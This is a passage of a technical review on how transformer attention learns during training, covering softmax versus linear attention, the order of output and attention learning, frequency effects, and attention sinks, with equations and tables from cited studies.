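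Linear attention replaces e^(sᵢ) with 1 + sᵢ and does not divide by the total. Duranthon and colleagues compared it with softmax on inputs of L tokens in which the informative token is shifted along a hidden direction with signal strength ν. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the error of linear attention is

L(L − 1)/(L² + ν(L − 1)).

For ten tokens and ν = 100, this is 0.09. As the signal gets stronger, the error falls like L/ν, whereas the error of softmax attention falls exponentially in ν. (The paper prints the limit for linear attention as L/((L − 1)ν), which does not follow from its exact formula.)

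The difference is larger when the informative token is the one that lies furthest along the hidden direction. Softmax attention can bring the error to zero at any sequence length, but the paper's formula gives linear attention an error of about 0.66 for 10 tokens, 0.93 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. A few large scores cannot dominate a long sum unless the weights grow fast enough with the score.

But softmax can also beat linear attention without selecting anything. If ν is zero, no token stands out, and the best softmax head averages all tokens equally. For inputs of one, two or three tokens, each length equally common, the softmax head's error is 0.39, against 0.50 for linear attention. The whole advantage comes from dividing by the total, which adjusts the average to the length of the input. Better performance with softmax therefore does not by itself show that a head selects features.

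The calculations for linear attention assume unlimited data. They also assume that the learned key direction has no component along the true value direction, and vice versa. For finite samples, Duranthon and colleagues used the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Its predictions closely matched simulations with three-token inputs, and softmax had the lower error in every setting tested. In language models, softmax's advantage similarly depends on the task. Duranthon and colleagues reproduce other researchers' results for models of matched size, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, with and without softmax attention. The models performed about equally well on general language tests, but those with softmax were consistently better at retrieving a specific fact from a long text.

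### Why the output layer has to learn first

Even when a task requires selection, attention may not learn it from the start. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* studies the task of detecting whether a word contains a target symbol. The alphabet has d symbols, and the words are random and vary in length. Half of them contain the target. The model has one attention score and one output weight for each symbol. Its prediction is the attention-weighted average of the output weights of the symbols in the word, minus 1. The ideal prediction is +1 if the target is present and −1 if it is not. This requires an output weight of 2 for the target and 0 for every other symbol, with nearly all the attention on the target whenever it occurs.

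Training only the attention scores fails because the fixed output weights may give the target the lowest value. Adding the target to a word can then never raise the average, however the head distributes its attention. Training only the output weights fails because the fixed attention may give the target the lowest score, and a single occurrence in a long word then barely affects the average. A huge output weight could compensate, but the prediction would be far too high for words made up entirely of the target. With d heads, each fixed on a different symbol, training only the output weights would be enough. The paper proves that on the order of √d heads is too few if the output weights are not too large.

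Taking a single gradient step on attention and then fully training the output weights also fails. If the output weights start out equal, every token is equally helpful, so the attention gradient is zero. If they start out unequal, the gradient is not zero, but the initial differences are unrelated to the target. For any starting output weights and any step size, there is a target symbol that the model cannot learn by training in this order.

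Training works when it updates the output weights first, then attention, then the output weights again. All parameters start at zero, so the model at first predicts −1 for every word and is wrong only on words that contain the target. The first output step therefore raises each symbol's output weight in proportion to its average share of those words. With 50 symbols, the target has an average share of 0.04 and every other symbol about 0.02, so a step of size 20 gives the target an output weight of 0.8 and the others about 0.39. The target is now more helpful than the other symbols, so the attention step raises its score relative to theirs. The last phase brings the output weights close to their ideal values.

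For this example and a final loss of 0.01, the theorem requires an attention step size of more than 25,000, followed by about 2,260 output steps of size 1. Ordinary joint training is more gradual but follows a similar order. With 50 symbols, the output weights separated first, then the attention began to move noticeably around step 31 and was nearly saturated by step 127.

The paper also compares these training plans on other tasks. The numbers below are averages over 50 runs from random starting parameters. The first four columns show test accuracy, and the last shows test loss.

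| Training plan | Contains a symbol | Even pairs | In-context bigrams | Contains two symbols | Single-location regression (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Attention, output | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Output, attention | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
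| Both together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The even-pairs task is to check whether the first and last symbols of a string match. In the bigram task, the model must use pairs of adjacent tokens in its input to predict the next one. The three-phase plan matches joint training on every task in the table except the one that requires two symbols to be present. That task used four heads, and training attention alone did about as well as the three-phase plan. The random output weights of some heads may have happened to distinguish a target symbol, which would have given their attention a useful gradient from the start. The order of training may therefore matter less in wider models.

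### Does attention discover relevance or amplify it?

In the symbol task, the first output step already distinguishes the target from the other symbols while attention is still uniform. This suggests that attention amplifies a difference the output layer has already learned. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion for translation and text classification in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*. They added an attention layer to LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time.

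They trained one copy of each model normally and another with its attention frozen at uniform weights. In the frozen copy, they measured how strongly each input word on its own predicted the correct output. The word with the most attention in the normal model ranked in the top 5% by this measure in 53% of cases for IMDB film reviews, 65% for a set of newsgroup posts and 36% for a German–English translation dataset, compared with about 5 to 7% by chance. Much of the eventual attention pattern could therefore be predicted from a model whose attention was never trained.

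A copying task tests the amplification account more directly. Every input contained the same 40 words in a different order, and the model had to reproduce it. Since every input word occurred with every output word equally often, uniform attention gave the output layer no way to learn which word corresponded to which. The model failed to learn the task in some of the 20 runs. When the 40 words came from a vocabulary of 60, so that different inputs contained different words, it succeeded every time. The failures support the amplification account, but the runs that succeeded with the same 40 words in every input show that attention can sometimes be learned without a clear signal from word counts.

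Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived how long this early stage lasts in a simplified model. The target output is a linear function of the last of T tokens, each with d entries. The model learns an output matrix and one attention score per position. Let w be the part of the output matrix that matches the correct one, and g the logit gap in favour of the last token. Both start at zero, and near the start they follow

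rate of change of w = (1 + g)/(T√d)

rate of change of g = w/(T√d).

At first only w grows, because the rate of change of the gap g is proportional to w. Once w is positive, g begins to grow too, and each speeds up the other. The loss stays almost flat for a time roughly proportional to T√d, then falls sharply. Quadrupling the input length makes this plateau a little more than four times as long.

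Repetition in the data shortens the plateau. If the informative token appears B times in each input, uniform attention already gives it B times as much weight, and the plateau becomes about B times shorter. Repeating the same informative token across different inputs also shortens the plateau. With 64 entries per token, Zucchet and colleagues found that using one particular token in half of the inputs made the plateau about four times shorter, even when they measured the loss on data without repetition. The output layer learns the repeated case quickly, which increases attention to the right position, and this helps the model learn the other cases. The same trends appeared in a two-layer transformer, although the exact exponents differed and the input included a marker for the informative tokens.

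"Amplify" fairly describes how attention learns which kinds of token matter, but it understates what attention adds. On the bigram task, training only the output weights reached an accuracy of 0.16, while one output step followed by one attention step reached 1.00. Attention could locate the relevant token in each new input, whereas the output layer had only a weak average tendency across the training data.

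Amplification also has the same weakness as signed frequencies, because attention can grow on a token that merely appears alongside the informative one. The symbol task doesn't test this, because its symbols are drawn independently at random.

### How relative speed sets the amount of concentration

The output layer has to learn something before attention can, but if it learns too quickly, it removes the need for attention to concentrate. Vashisht and Ramaswamy describe this trade-off with two equations for a one-layer model. As in their experiments, each of M classes has b distinct tokens, and the other tokens are uninformative. All the relevant token vectors are orthogonal, and the weights start at zero. Under gradient flow on the population loss, two numbers then describe the whole model: the strength u of the output-value weights and the logit gap g in favour of the informative tokens.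 With α as the attention mass on those tokens, they follow

rate of change of u = η_OV × α / (b(e^(αu) + M − 1))

rate of change of g = η_QK × (M − 1)α(1 − α)u / (Mb²(e^(αu) + M − 1)).

Here η_OV and η_QK are the learning rates of the output-value and query-key weights. The exponential in both denominators slows learning as the predictions improve, so u grows only like ln t, where t is training time. Dividing the second equation by the first cancels the exponential and gives

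change in g per unit change in u = (η_QK/η_OV) × (M − 1)(1 − α)u/(Mb).

The larger u is, the more g grows for each further increase in u. As long as α stays clearly below 1, g therefore grows like u², or (ln t)², times the ratio of the learning rates. As α approaches 1, the factor 1 − α slows this growth.

The loss depends only on the product αu, so strong output-value weights can compensate for weak attention. The table shows the solution for the sizes in the paper's simulations, with 5 classes, 50 distinct tokens per class, and inputs of 5 informative and 50 uninformative tokens. Each row describes the model when its loss reaches 0.001. At the start, attention is uniform, so the 5 informative tokens together receive 0.09 of it.

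| Query-key rate divided by output-value rate | Attention mass on informative tokens | Output-value strength u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 38 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 8.5 |

All five models make nearly perfect predictions, but their attention ranges from almost uniform to almost fully concentrated. With unlimited training, the attention mass would approach 1 in every row, but for the ratio of 0.01 it would not reach 0.9 until the loss had fallen below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. The limit is therefore a poor guide to attention in a model trained only to an ordinary loss.

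Concentration makes learning faster. If attention were held fixed in these equations, the time to reach a given loss would be proportional to 1/α², so uniform attention would take about 120 times as long as fully concentrated attention. This is why the gradient points toward greater concentration while the loss is high.

The way a model stores its weights also affects how fast attention learns relative to the output. A standard transformer has separate output and value matrices, and the gradient of each is multiplied by the other, so their product learns faster as the matrices grow. In Vashisht and Ramaswamy's experiments with equal learning rates, models with separate matrices often predicted correctly with little attention on the informative tokens. Merging the two matrices slowed output learning and produced sharper attention. The max-margin theorems with a fixed prediction head are the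 extreme case, because only attention can lower the loss. Attention probably concentrates less in a standard transformer than these theorems imply.

### Faster query-key learning on real text

Vashisht and Ramaswamy tested the prediction on three datasets with the relevant tokens marked. SQuAD consists of questions about a passage, and the relevant tokens are the answer. The agreement task tests whether the model matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. HateXplain contains social media posts in which annotators marked the words that justify the label. On each dataset, the baseline used one learning rate for all parameters, and the modified version raised the rate only for the query-key weights.

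In the table, high attention is the percentage of cases in which the relevant tokens received more than half of the attention. The results are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Layers | Query-key rate multiplied by | High attention, baseline | High attention, faster query-key learning | Test performance, baseline | Test performance, faster query-key learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 6 | 20 | 12.65% | 42.95% | F1 56.11 | F1 56.86 |
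| Subject–verb agreement | 1 | 100 | 41.67% | 76.85% | 92.43% | 93.41% |
| HateXplain | 1 | 30 | 0.00% | 43.50% | 55.74% | 56.90% |

F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. On SQuAD, the increase in high attention is much larger than its 95% confidence intervals (±2.34 and ±7.29 percentage points). The intervals for F1 overlap, as do those for test accuracy on HateXplain. The gain on the agreement task is clearer but only one percentage point.

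These results partly support the selection view, because much of the attention weight added by faster query-key learning went to tokens that people had marked as relevant, rather than to arbitrary tokens as polarization might suggest. But the baseline models performed almost as well without that concentration. On HateXplain, both versions had a training accuracy of nearly 90% and a test accuracy of about 56%, so attending to the marked words did little to help the model generalize.

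The effect was also weaker in some other measurements. On SQuAD, the average share of attention on relevant tokens, traced through all six layers, was only 0.06 for the baseline and 0.10 for the modified model. On HateXplain, the percentage of cases with high attention rose from 4.54% to 9.86% in two-layer models and from 8.89% to 12.89% in four-layer models. One possible reason for the smaller change is that deeper models can move information between positions before the last layer, whereas a single attention layer has to locate the relevant words by itself.

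Vashisht and Ramaswamy caution that attention that is sharper, or agrees more closely with human annotations, is not necessarily a trustworthy explanation of a model's reasoning. Researchers have long disputed whether attention can serve as an explanation at all. Vashisht and Ramaswamy also describe the learning rate as only one way to change the balance between the two sets of weights. Unequal initial sizes, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and gradient normalization might have similar effects, but they left these for future work.

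## Does attention go to informative tokens or to frequent ones?

In some analyses, attention moves towards informative tokens from the first step, while in others it goes first to the most frequent token, even when that token is irrelevant to the answer. How fast the query-key weights learn relative to the output-value weights affects how far attention concentrates, but it doesn't determine which tokens gain attention.

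Frequent tokens receive more total attention even before training. If one word makes up 70% of an input, uniform attention gives it an attention mass of 0.7. The disagreement is about whether training then raises or lowers the attention score of frequent tokens relative to rarer ones.

### Distinct and common tokens

In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that predicts the next token. They call a context token distinct if it occurs with only one next token, and common if it occurs with several. Vashisht and Ramaswamy illustrate this with sentences such as "cat sat on the mat" and "dog sat on the rug". "Sat" and "on" are common because they occur with both endings, while "cat" and "dog" are distinct.

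The model has a separate attention score for each pair of last token and context token, and all scores start at zero. The analysis assumes that inputs are very long and carry no positional information, and that the decoder, which stands in for the output-value weights, learns much faster than the scores. Under these assumptions, the score of every distinct token rises throughout training. If there is only one common token, its score falls. With several common tokens, the proof needs further conditions.

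Among distinct tokens, the more frequent ones still gain attention at the expense of the rarer ones. Suppose "cat" and "purr" both occur only before "mat", and make up 2% and 1% of the context. They identify the next token equally well, but "cat" starts with twice the attention mass. Tian and colleagues prove that the squared ratio of the two masses, minus 1, grows by a factor of e^(2Δ), where Δ is the rise in the score of "cat". A rise of 1 increases the ratio from 2 to about 4.8. Distinct tokens therefore lose their share of attention in order, starting with the rarest. This preference for frequent tokens comes from the data, unlike the lead in the polarization theorem, which comes from random starting values.

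The process then slows sharply, after about

2K ln M / η_Y

steps, where K is the number of possible next tokens, M the vocabulary size and η_Y the decoder's learning rate. For K = 10, M = 1,000 and η_Y = 0.1, this is about 1,400 steps. Before that point the factor e^(2Δ) can grow like a power of training time, and afterwards it grows only logarithmically. The pattern looks frozen while several tokens still share the weight, although in the formula the most frequent distinct token never quite stops gaining. A faster decoder brings the freeze forward and leaves attention more evenly spread, the same trade-off that Vashisht and Ramaswamy later described.

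In simulations with two classes and 30 tokens, plain gradient descent concentrated attention on the most frequent distinct tokens. Adam, the optimiser that most language models use, picked different subsets of distinct tokens at different learning rates. Tian and colleagues also trained one-layer and three-layer transformers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Attention in the first layer became sparse and then stopped changing, which supports the predicted freeze. But sparsity alone doesn't show that the remaining attention was on distinct tokens.

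The definition is also so strict that a word occurring before only two of 10,000 possible next tokens counts as common, even though it is highly informative. Almost every word in ordinary text would count as common.

### Why the most frequent token can come first

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a different early phase in *Focus and Dilution*. Their sequences come from a Markov chain in which each token repeats the previous one with probability λ and is otherwise drawn at random according to fixed token frequencies.

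In one example, four tokens have frequencies 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and λ = 0.8. After the frequent token, the next token is the same one 94% of the time. After a rare token, the next is that rare token again 82% of the time and the frequent token 14% of the time. Tokens before the current one don't help predict the next. The model has one layer and no position information, so it can find the current token only by its identity. The useful pattern, which training reaches indirectly, is for each token to attend to copies of itself.

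Training begins with a stage called condensation. All parameters start close to zero, so at first the attention scores receive almost no gradient, and only the embeddings and the output matrix grow. Every embedding lines up along a single direction, with a length proportional to the token's frequency, and the output matrix shifts predictions towards tokens of above-average frequency. The model soon predicts probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 after every token, which reflect how common each token is and don't depend on the context.

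This state is a saddle point. Small changes to the embeddings or the output matrix no longer lower the loss, but the query-key weights are unstable and grow exponentially. The attention score from token i to token j becomes proportional to the product of their frequencies, so every token's highest score is for the frequent token. Chen and colleagues call this phase "focus".

Their gradient formula shows why tokens that gain nothing from this pattern adopt it too. After condensation, all values push the prediction towards the frequent token, and the frequent token's own value pushes hardest. A stronger push helps when the current token is the frequent one, since the right probability is 0.94 and the model predicts 0.7. It hurts when the current token is rare, since the right probability is then 0.14. But all the queries point the same way, so their scores can only rise or fall together. Up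 to a common factor, token i contributes

πᵢ²(πᵢ − S)

to the growth of the scores, where πᵢ is its frequency and S is the sum of all the squared frequencies, here 0.52. The frequent token contributes 0.088 and the three rare tokens together contribute −0.013. The frequent token prevails, and the rare ones get an attention pattern that makes their predictions worse.

### Dilution and the next cycle

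Attention then becomes less concentrated because the embeddings change. While the embeddings share one direction, token i's attention score for token j is the product of their embeddings' lengths and the strength of the query-key weights. Chen and colleagues prove that the frequent token's embedding and the rare tokens' embeddings must now move in opposite ways. In their experiments, the rare tokens' embeddings shrank.

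Suppose the strength is 3 and the lengths are 2.1 for the frequent token and 0.3 for the rare ones. For a rare token's attention, the frequent token's score is 1.6 higher than the others', so the frequent token receives 0.92 of the attention. If the lengths change to 2.2 and 0.1, the gap falls to 0.6 and the frequent token's share falls to 0.81, closer to the 0.70 it would receive under uniform attention. In both cases, the frequent token's own attention stays almost entirely on itself.

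Dilution removes a bad preference but does not create a good one. As long as all embeddings share a direction, a rare token's attention score for its own copies cannot exceed its score for the frequent token, whose embedding is longer. The rare token needs its own direction, but if the rare tokens were equally frequent, training could stall at a point where every gradient vanishes. Chen and colleagues analysed a case with three tokens, in which the frequencies of the two rare ones differ by a small amount of order δ. Under a mild condition, this difference creates an instability that grows at a rate proportional to δ and pushes the embeddings off the shared line. Tokens that are nearly equal in frequency should therefore take longer to separate.

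An experiment tested the sequence of stages on four tokens with frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, using 100,000 sequences of 20 tokens. Between steps 350 and 550, all four tokens increased their attention to the most frequent one. Afterwards that token attended to itself, and the other three reduced their attention to it. The embeddings of the rarer tokens shrank and then grew in new directions. The cycle then repeated with the second most frequent token in place of the first.

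The same one-layer model behaved similarly on real text. On WikiText, Chen and colleagues tracked the attention of the word "continue" during training, in an input that also contained "the", a comma and a whitespace token. Its attention first spread out, then concentrated on the whitespace, spread out again and finally settled on "continue" itself. On TinyStories, a set of short, simple stories, attention also favoured very frequent tokens early in training and later moved away from them. Chen and colleagues argue that early training approximates a model that predicts each word from the one before. In such a model, a token should attend to itself.

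This evidence comes from one layer, one head and a few tracked words. It shows that an early preference for frequent tokens can appear in natural text and then fade, but not how often this happens in large models.

### A frequent feature that loses attention first

Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, proved nearly the opposite about how attention first shifts during training. Each prompt contains examples of a linear function, and the model must predict the function's value at a new input, the query. Every input is one of K mutually perpendicular features. One dominant feature makes up a constant fraction of the examples, and each of the others makes up a fraction of order 1/K. Only examples with the same feature as the query are informative.

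If the query has the dominant feature, uniform attention already puts much of its mass on the right examples, and the time to reach a given error doesn't depend on K. If the query has a rare feature, learning takes on the order of K² log K steps plus a term that depends on the target error, and passes through four phases:

1. The dominant feature's score falls by about half of ln K, while the other scores hardly change.
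2. That fall slows, and growth in the target feature's score takes over.
3. The target's score rises quickly until its examples hold a substantial share of the attention.
4. The attention mass on the target approaches 1 and the error approaches its minimum.

Huang and colleagues' update formula explains the order. Suppose the dominant feature has half the examples and 50 rare features have 1% each. For a query with a rare feature, the dominant feature's score at first falls about ten times as fast as the target's rises. The dominant examples have the largest share of the average, so they add the most error, and reducing their weight lowers the error fastest.

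The model has no stage of learning overall frequencies, because its value weights are fixed at the correct setting from the start. The function also varies randomly around zero from prompt to prompt, so there is no typical answer to learn. In the Markov model, the stage of learning overall frequencies leads to the harmful attention to the frequent token.

In both analyses, cases involving frequent tokens are learned sooner. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports the same order in language models' predictions, with the average learning time falling steadily as a token's frequency rises. Because that result is about prediction, it doesn't show where the models attend.

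### Repetition, input length and the timing of sparse attention

Frequency is helpful when the frequent token is the informative one, which is why repetition shortened the initial plateau in the work of Zucchet and colleagues. For their two-layer transformer, they fitted a plateau length of

0.76 × d^1.29 × T^0.80 × B^(−0.80),

where T is the input length, d the number of entries per token and B the number of times the informative token appears in each input. Doubling the input length makes the wait about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the repetition cancels this. The exponents depend on the architecture, the task and the optimiser, and plain gradient descent was much slower than Adam.

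Zucchet and colleagues also studied associative recall, in which the input lists pairs of tokens and the model has to give the partner of a queried token. The length of the plateau grew with the 0.79 power of the vocabulary size and the 2.25 power of the number of pairs, so doubling the number of pairs made the plateau nearly five times as long. They suggest that the second exponent is high because two attention layers have to learn sparse patterns together. Repeating the queried token within an input made learning up to four times faster, as measured on test data without repetition. Querying two tokens more often than the others across the training set made learning up to twice as fast.

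Repetition can speed up selection, but too much of it led models to a solution that doesn't require selection. If the queried token appears several times with its partner, a model can answer by choosing the most frequent value in the input, without matching anything to the query. Models trained on heavily repetitive data generalized poorly to inputs without repetition, although some began to improve late in training.

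### Several patterns, learned one after another

When a task needs several sparse patterns, the size of each pattern's effect on the output can determine the order in which a model learns them. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer model with three heads on sequences in which the next token depends on the previous 12 positions. The positions form three groups of four, and each group influences the next token with a different strength. Every full context contains all 12 positions, so frequency can't explain a preference for one group.

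Attention was uniform at the start. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. The heads still competed before they specialized even when the order of importance was reversed so that distant positions mattered most.

The gaps in importance determined how separate the stages were. When each group was 1.5 times as strong as the next, there were three clear stages. When all three were equally strong, random differences determined which one the model learned first, and it then learned the other two together. If the attention parameters started at exactly zero, the heads remained identical and learned only one pattern. Training completed fewer stages with small datasets. A model trained on 600 sequences gave the weakest group very little weight, even though that group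 affected the answer.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied when attention patterns form as the amount of training data increases. Their Bayesian theory gives the most probable attention pattern for a given number of training sequences, balancing the fit to the data against a preference for small weights. The task is to copy the preceding token, which is the first half of an induction head. In their experiments, softmax attention stayed uniform until about 300 sequences, then jumped to the copying pattern, and the loss dropped abruptly. Linear attention averaged evenly over the context at 100 sequences and shifted gradually towards copying as the data increased.

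For inputs of length L, the predicted softmax threshold grows like L ln²L. The ln²L factor arises because the logit gap needed to single out one token grows like ln L, and the preference for small weights penalizes the square of that gap. Going from 25 to 100 tokens raises the predicted threshold about eightfold. Networks trained with Adam matched the prediction closely.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax transition has no precursor across models trained on increasing amounts of data. Within a single training run, however, Zucchet and colleagues found that the output weights grow during the plateau, before attention moves, so the parameters can show an early sign of the change even while the loss is almost flat.

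### A frequent useless word and a rare decisive one

A small example shows when attention should start in the wrong direction. Suppose 90% of the words in every review are "film". The rest are "superb" in positive reviews and "dreadful" in negative ones, so "film" carries no information about the label. The model has one attention score and one value for each word, all starting at zero. A value above zero pushes the prediction towards "positive". With logistic loss, the first small gradient step changes only the values, and the next step begins to change the scores.

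The table gives these changes for two datasets. The value changes are multiples of the step size, and the score changes are multiples of its square.

| Word | Value, half the reviews positive | Score, half positive | Value, 80% positive | Score, 80% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | −0.0011 | +0.27 | +0.0058 |
| superb | +0.025 | +0.0006 | +0.04 | −0.0083 |
| dreadful | −0.025 | +0.0006 | −0.01 | +0.0025 |

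With balanced labels, the updates to the value of "film" from positive and negative reviews cancel, and attention immediately moves to the decisive words. If 80% of the reviews are positive, "film" quickly acquires the largest value, because raising it is the fastest way to predict "positive" more often. Each value is half the word's signed frequency, which is no longer zero for "film". Attention then shifts towards "film" in both positive and negative reviews.

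The detour is temporary. Once the model predicts "positive" with 80% probability for every review, the value of "film" stops growing. The score of "film" then begins to fall as the values of "superb" and "dreadful" continue to move apart. A bias term in the output layer would weaken the detour, because it could learn the 80% probability by itself.

Here is what each mechanism implies for such reviews. The example breaks some of the theorems' assumptions, so these are extrapolations.

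| Source | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | "Film" loses weight from the first step | Decisive words hold more weight, then the pattern nearly freezes |
| Chen and colleagues | "Film" gains weight if one label is more common | "Film" loses its lead and the decisive words separate |
| Huang and colleagues | "Film" loses weight before the decisive words gain much | The decisive word takes nearly all the weight |
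| Zucchet and colleagues | Attention hardly moves, for longer if the decisive word is rarer | A rapid shift to the decisive word |
| Yüksel and colleagues | All heads favour the word with the strongest effect on the output | Heads divide the useful words between them |
| Lavie and colleagues | No prediction about time; attention stays uniform if data are scarce | The decisive word, if there are enough data |

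Large random starting values could change the early column, since polarization amplifies whichever word happens to be ahead.

### Which findings conflict

Tian et al. and Chen et al. disagree about where attention moves early in training, but their theorems are compatible because their assumptions differ. Tian et al. assume that every next token is equally common in training, as in the balanced reviews. They also give each pair of tokens its own score, so the pattern learned for a frequent token can't carry over to the others. Chen et al. assume unequal frequencies and shared embeddings. If all frequencies in their model were equal, the gradient that drives condensation and the term that drives focus would both be zero at the start. In the copying task of Lavie et al., where tokens are equally frequent, softmax attention went from uniform to correct without first concentrating on a frequent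 token.

As descriptions of language models, the two accounts do conflict, and the evidence favours the view that attention goes to frequent tokens first and distinct ones later. Natural text has very unequal token frequencies, and transformers share embeddings across all contexts. The temporary focus on whitespace in WikiText also fits Chen and colleagues' account better than a steady move towards distinct tokens.

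The conflict with Huang and colleagues has a similar source. In their analysis, attention to the frequent feature drops immediately because the values are already correct when attention starts to learn. In a model that trains both together, the values first have to become useful, and they may start by learning how common each answer is. A pretrained model learning a new task might be closer to their case, though none of these experiments tests that.

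There is less disagreement about the later stages of training. In every task here with a known answer, attention eventually moves towards tokens that help determine it, given enough training and data. Frequency then matters only as a tie-breaker between equally informative tokens. The stage of training therefore matters when attention maps serve as evidence. The head that processed "continue" would have looked like evidence of attention to an uninformative token at one checkpoint and of feature selection at a later one.

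## Heavy attention on tokens that carry no information

The small models that attended to frequent tokens early on lost this preference as training continued. In large language models, another kind of heavy attention on uninformative tokens grows with training. Many heads give much of their weight to an attention sink, usually the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Sinks are therefore the clearest counterexample to the idea that concentrated attention marks relevance. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that a token is a sink only if it contributes little to the task despite receiving heavy attention.

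### How common sinks are, and when they appear

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* counts a head as a sink head if the weight it gives the first token, averaged across positions, exceeds 0.3. On natural text of 64 tokens, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B passed this threshold, as did 97% in Mistral-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Another measure averages the first token's weight over all heads and layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites an average of 46.7% for a model with 15 billion parameters, and 83% in one of its layers. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) finds 60% of the attention mass on sink tokens in Mistral-7B.

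The first token's share of attention depends on input length. In small models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, it fell from 31.6% in inputs of 96 tokens to 12.6% in inputs of 768. An even split would have given the first token 1.0% and 0.13%, so relative to an even split, its share rose from about 30 times to 97 times.

Models that process both images and text can also have sinks among the image tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines ten such models. In seven of them, a few sink tokens receive between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image at the layer where sinks are strongest. In the other three, they receive at most 12%. The difference depends largely on which language model each one is built on.

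Neither meaning nor frequency explains why the first token becomes a sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges* reports that 91% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B were still sink heads when the input was a random sequence of tokens. In models with 60 million parameters, randomizing the first token of each training sequence raised the share of sink heads from 18% to 27%. When the first two tokens were both random, the sink moved mostly to the second.

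In the standard version of those models, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run and then grew stronger. They disappeared if the training data were too limited. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that doubling the training data for 7-billion-parameter models from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised the share of sink heads from 46% to 63%, while predictions improved. Poorly chosen learning rates lowered that share. Sinks therefore tend to accompany successful training, but this doesn't show that they cause it.

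### A fixed total with nothing to fetch

The most widely discussed explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1, even when no token is relevant to a head. The weight then has to go where it has little effect on the head's output, ideally to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

The first token suits this role because each position in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives the token a high attention score.

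*When Attention Sink Emerges* tests the explanation by giving each head an extra key that belongs to no token and has a value fixed at zero. The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, the first token was the sink in none, and the loss hardly changed. When the extra key had a large fixed value instead, the sink moved back to the first token. Spare attention thus went where it had the least effect on the output.

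Rizwan and colleagues varied the training objective while keeping the architecture fixed. Their models, with about a million parameters, had to find a key in a stretch of filler and return the value paired with it. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when the loss covered both the final answer and next-token predictions throughout the input, and 4.9% when the loss covered only the final answer. The models found the right value about equally often (32.0% and 33.3% of the time), but neither version learned the task well, since always returning some value from the input would have scored 25%. All three runs with the fuller loss had stronger attention sinks than any run without it. Varre and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the loss in their induction task.

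Layers that cannot reach the usual sink sometimes form a substitute. In the vision-language model Gemma-4, a few image tokens take 63% to 81% of the attention within the image in layers that cannot reach the sink in the text, while no image token takes a large share in layers that can. But in the small language models of *When Attention Sink Emerges*, sliding-window attention usually produced no new sink once the first token had dropped out of the window.

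### The trigger task

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* proves a formal version of this explanation for a specific task. Each input starts with a fixed marker, followed by tokens with random content, one of which also carries a trigger flag. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero.

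The theorem says that for any small ε and δ there is a loss η low enough to force a sink. Every one-layer softmax model with a loss of at most η gives the marker a weight of at least

1 − ε

at all positions without the trigger, with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs. The loss here is the largest error on any possible input at any position.

The proof works by contradiction. The marker's own position can attend only to the marker and must output zero, so the marker's value vector has to be close to zero. Suppose an ordinary token receives substantial weight at some other position without the trigger. The output there must also be close to zero, so that token's value has to be tiny too. Other tokens cannot always cancel it, because removing tokens from an input only raises the weights of those that remain, and a short enough input has none that could.

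At the trigger, the model has to output the content of ordinary tokens, using the same value matrix as at other positions. If that matrix erased their content, the model could not output it at the trigger. The head must therefore keep the values of ordinary tokens intact and use its attention weights to avoid them elsewhere.

The guarantee is weaker for models with several layers, where at least one layer must give the marker nearly all the weight at one or more positions without the trigger. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave the marker almost no weight, while other heads formed strong sinks.

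The theorem covers every accurate model, however it was trained, so polarization cannot be the whole cause of sinks in this task. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) object that the proof assumes any pair of tokens that can occur in an input can also occur right after the marker. Their own theorem drops this assumption and accounts for positional encodings. Under conditions that they checked in pretrained models, a head outputs zero if and only if it is a sink.

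### Limiting the mixing between tokens

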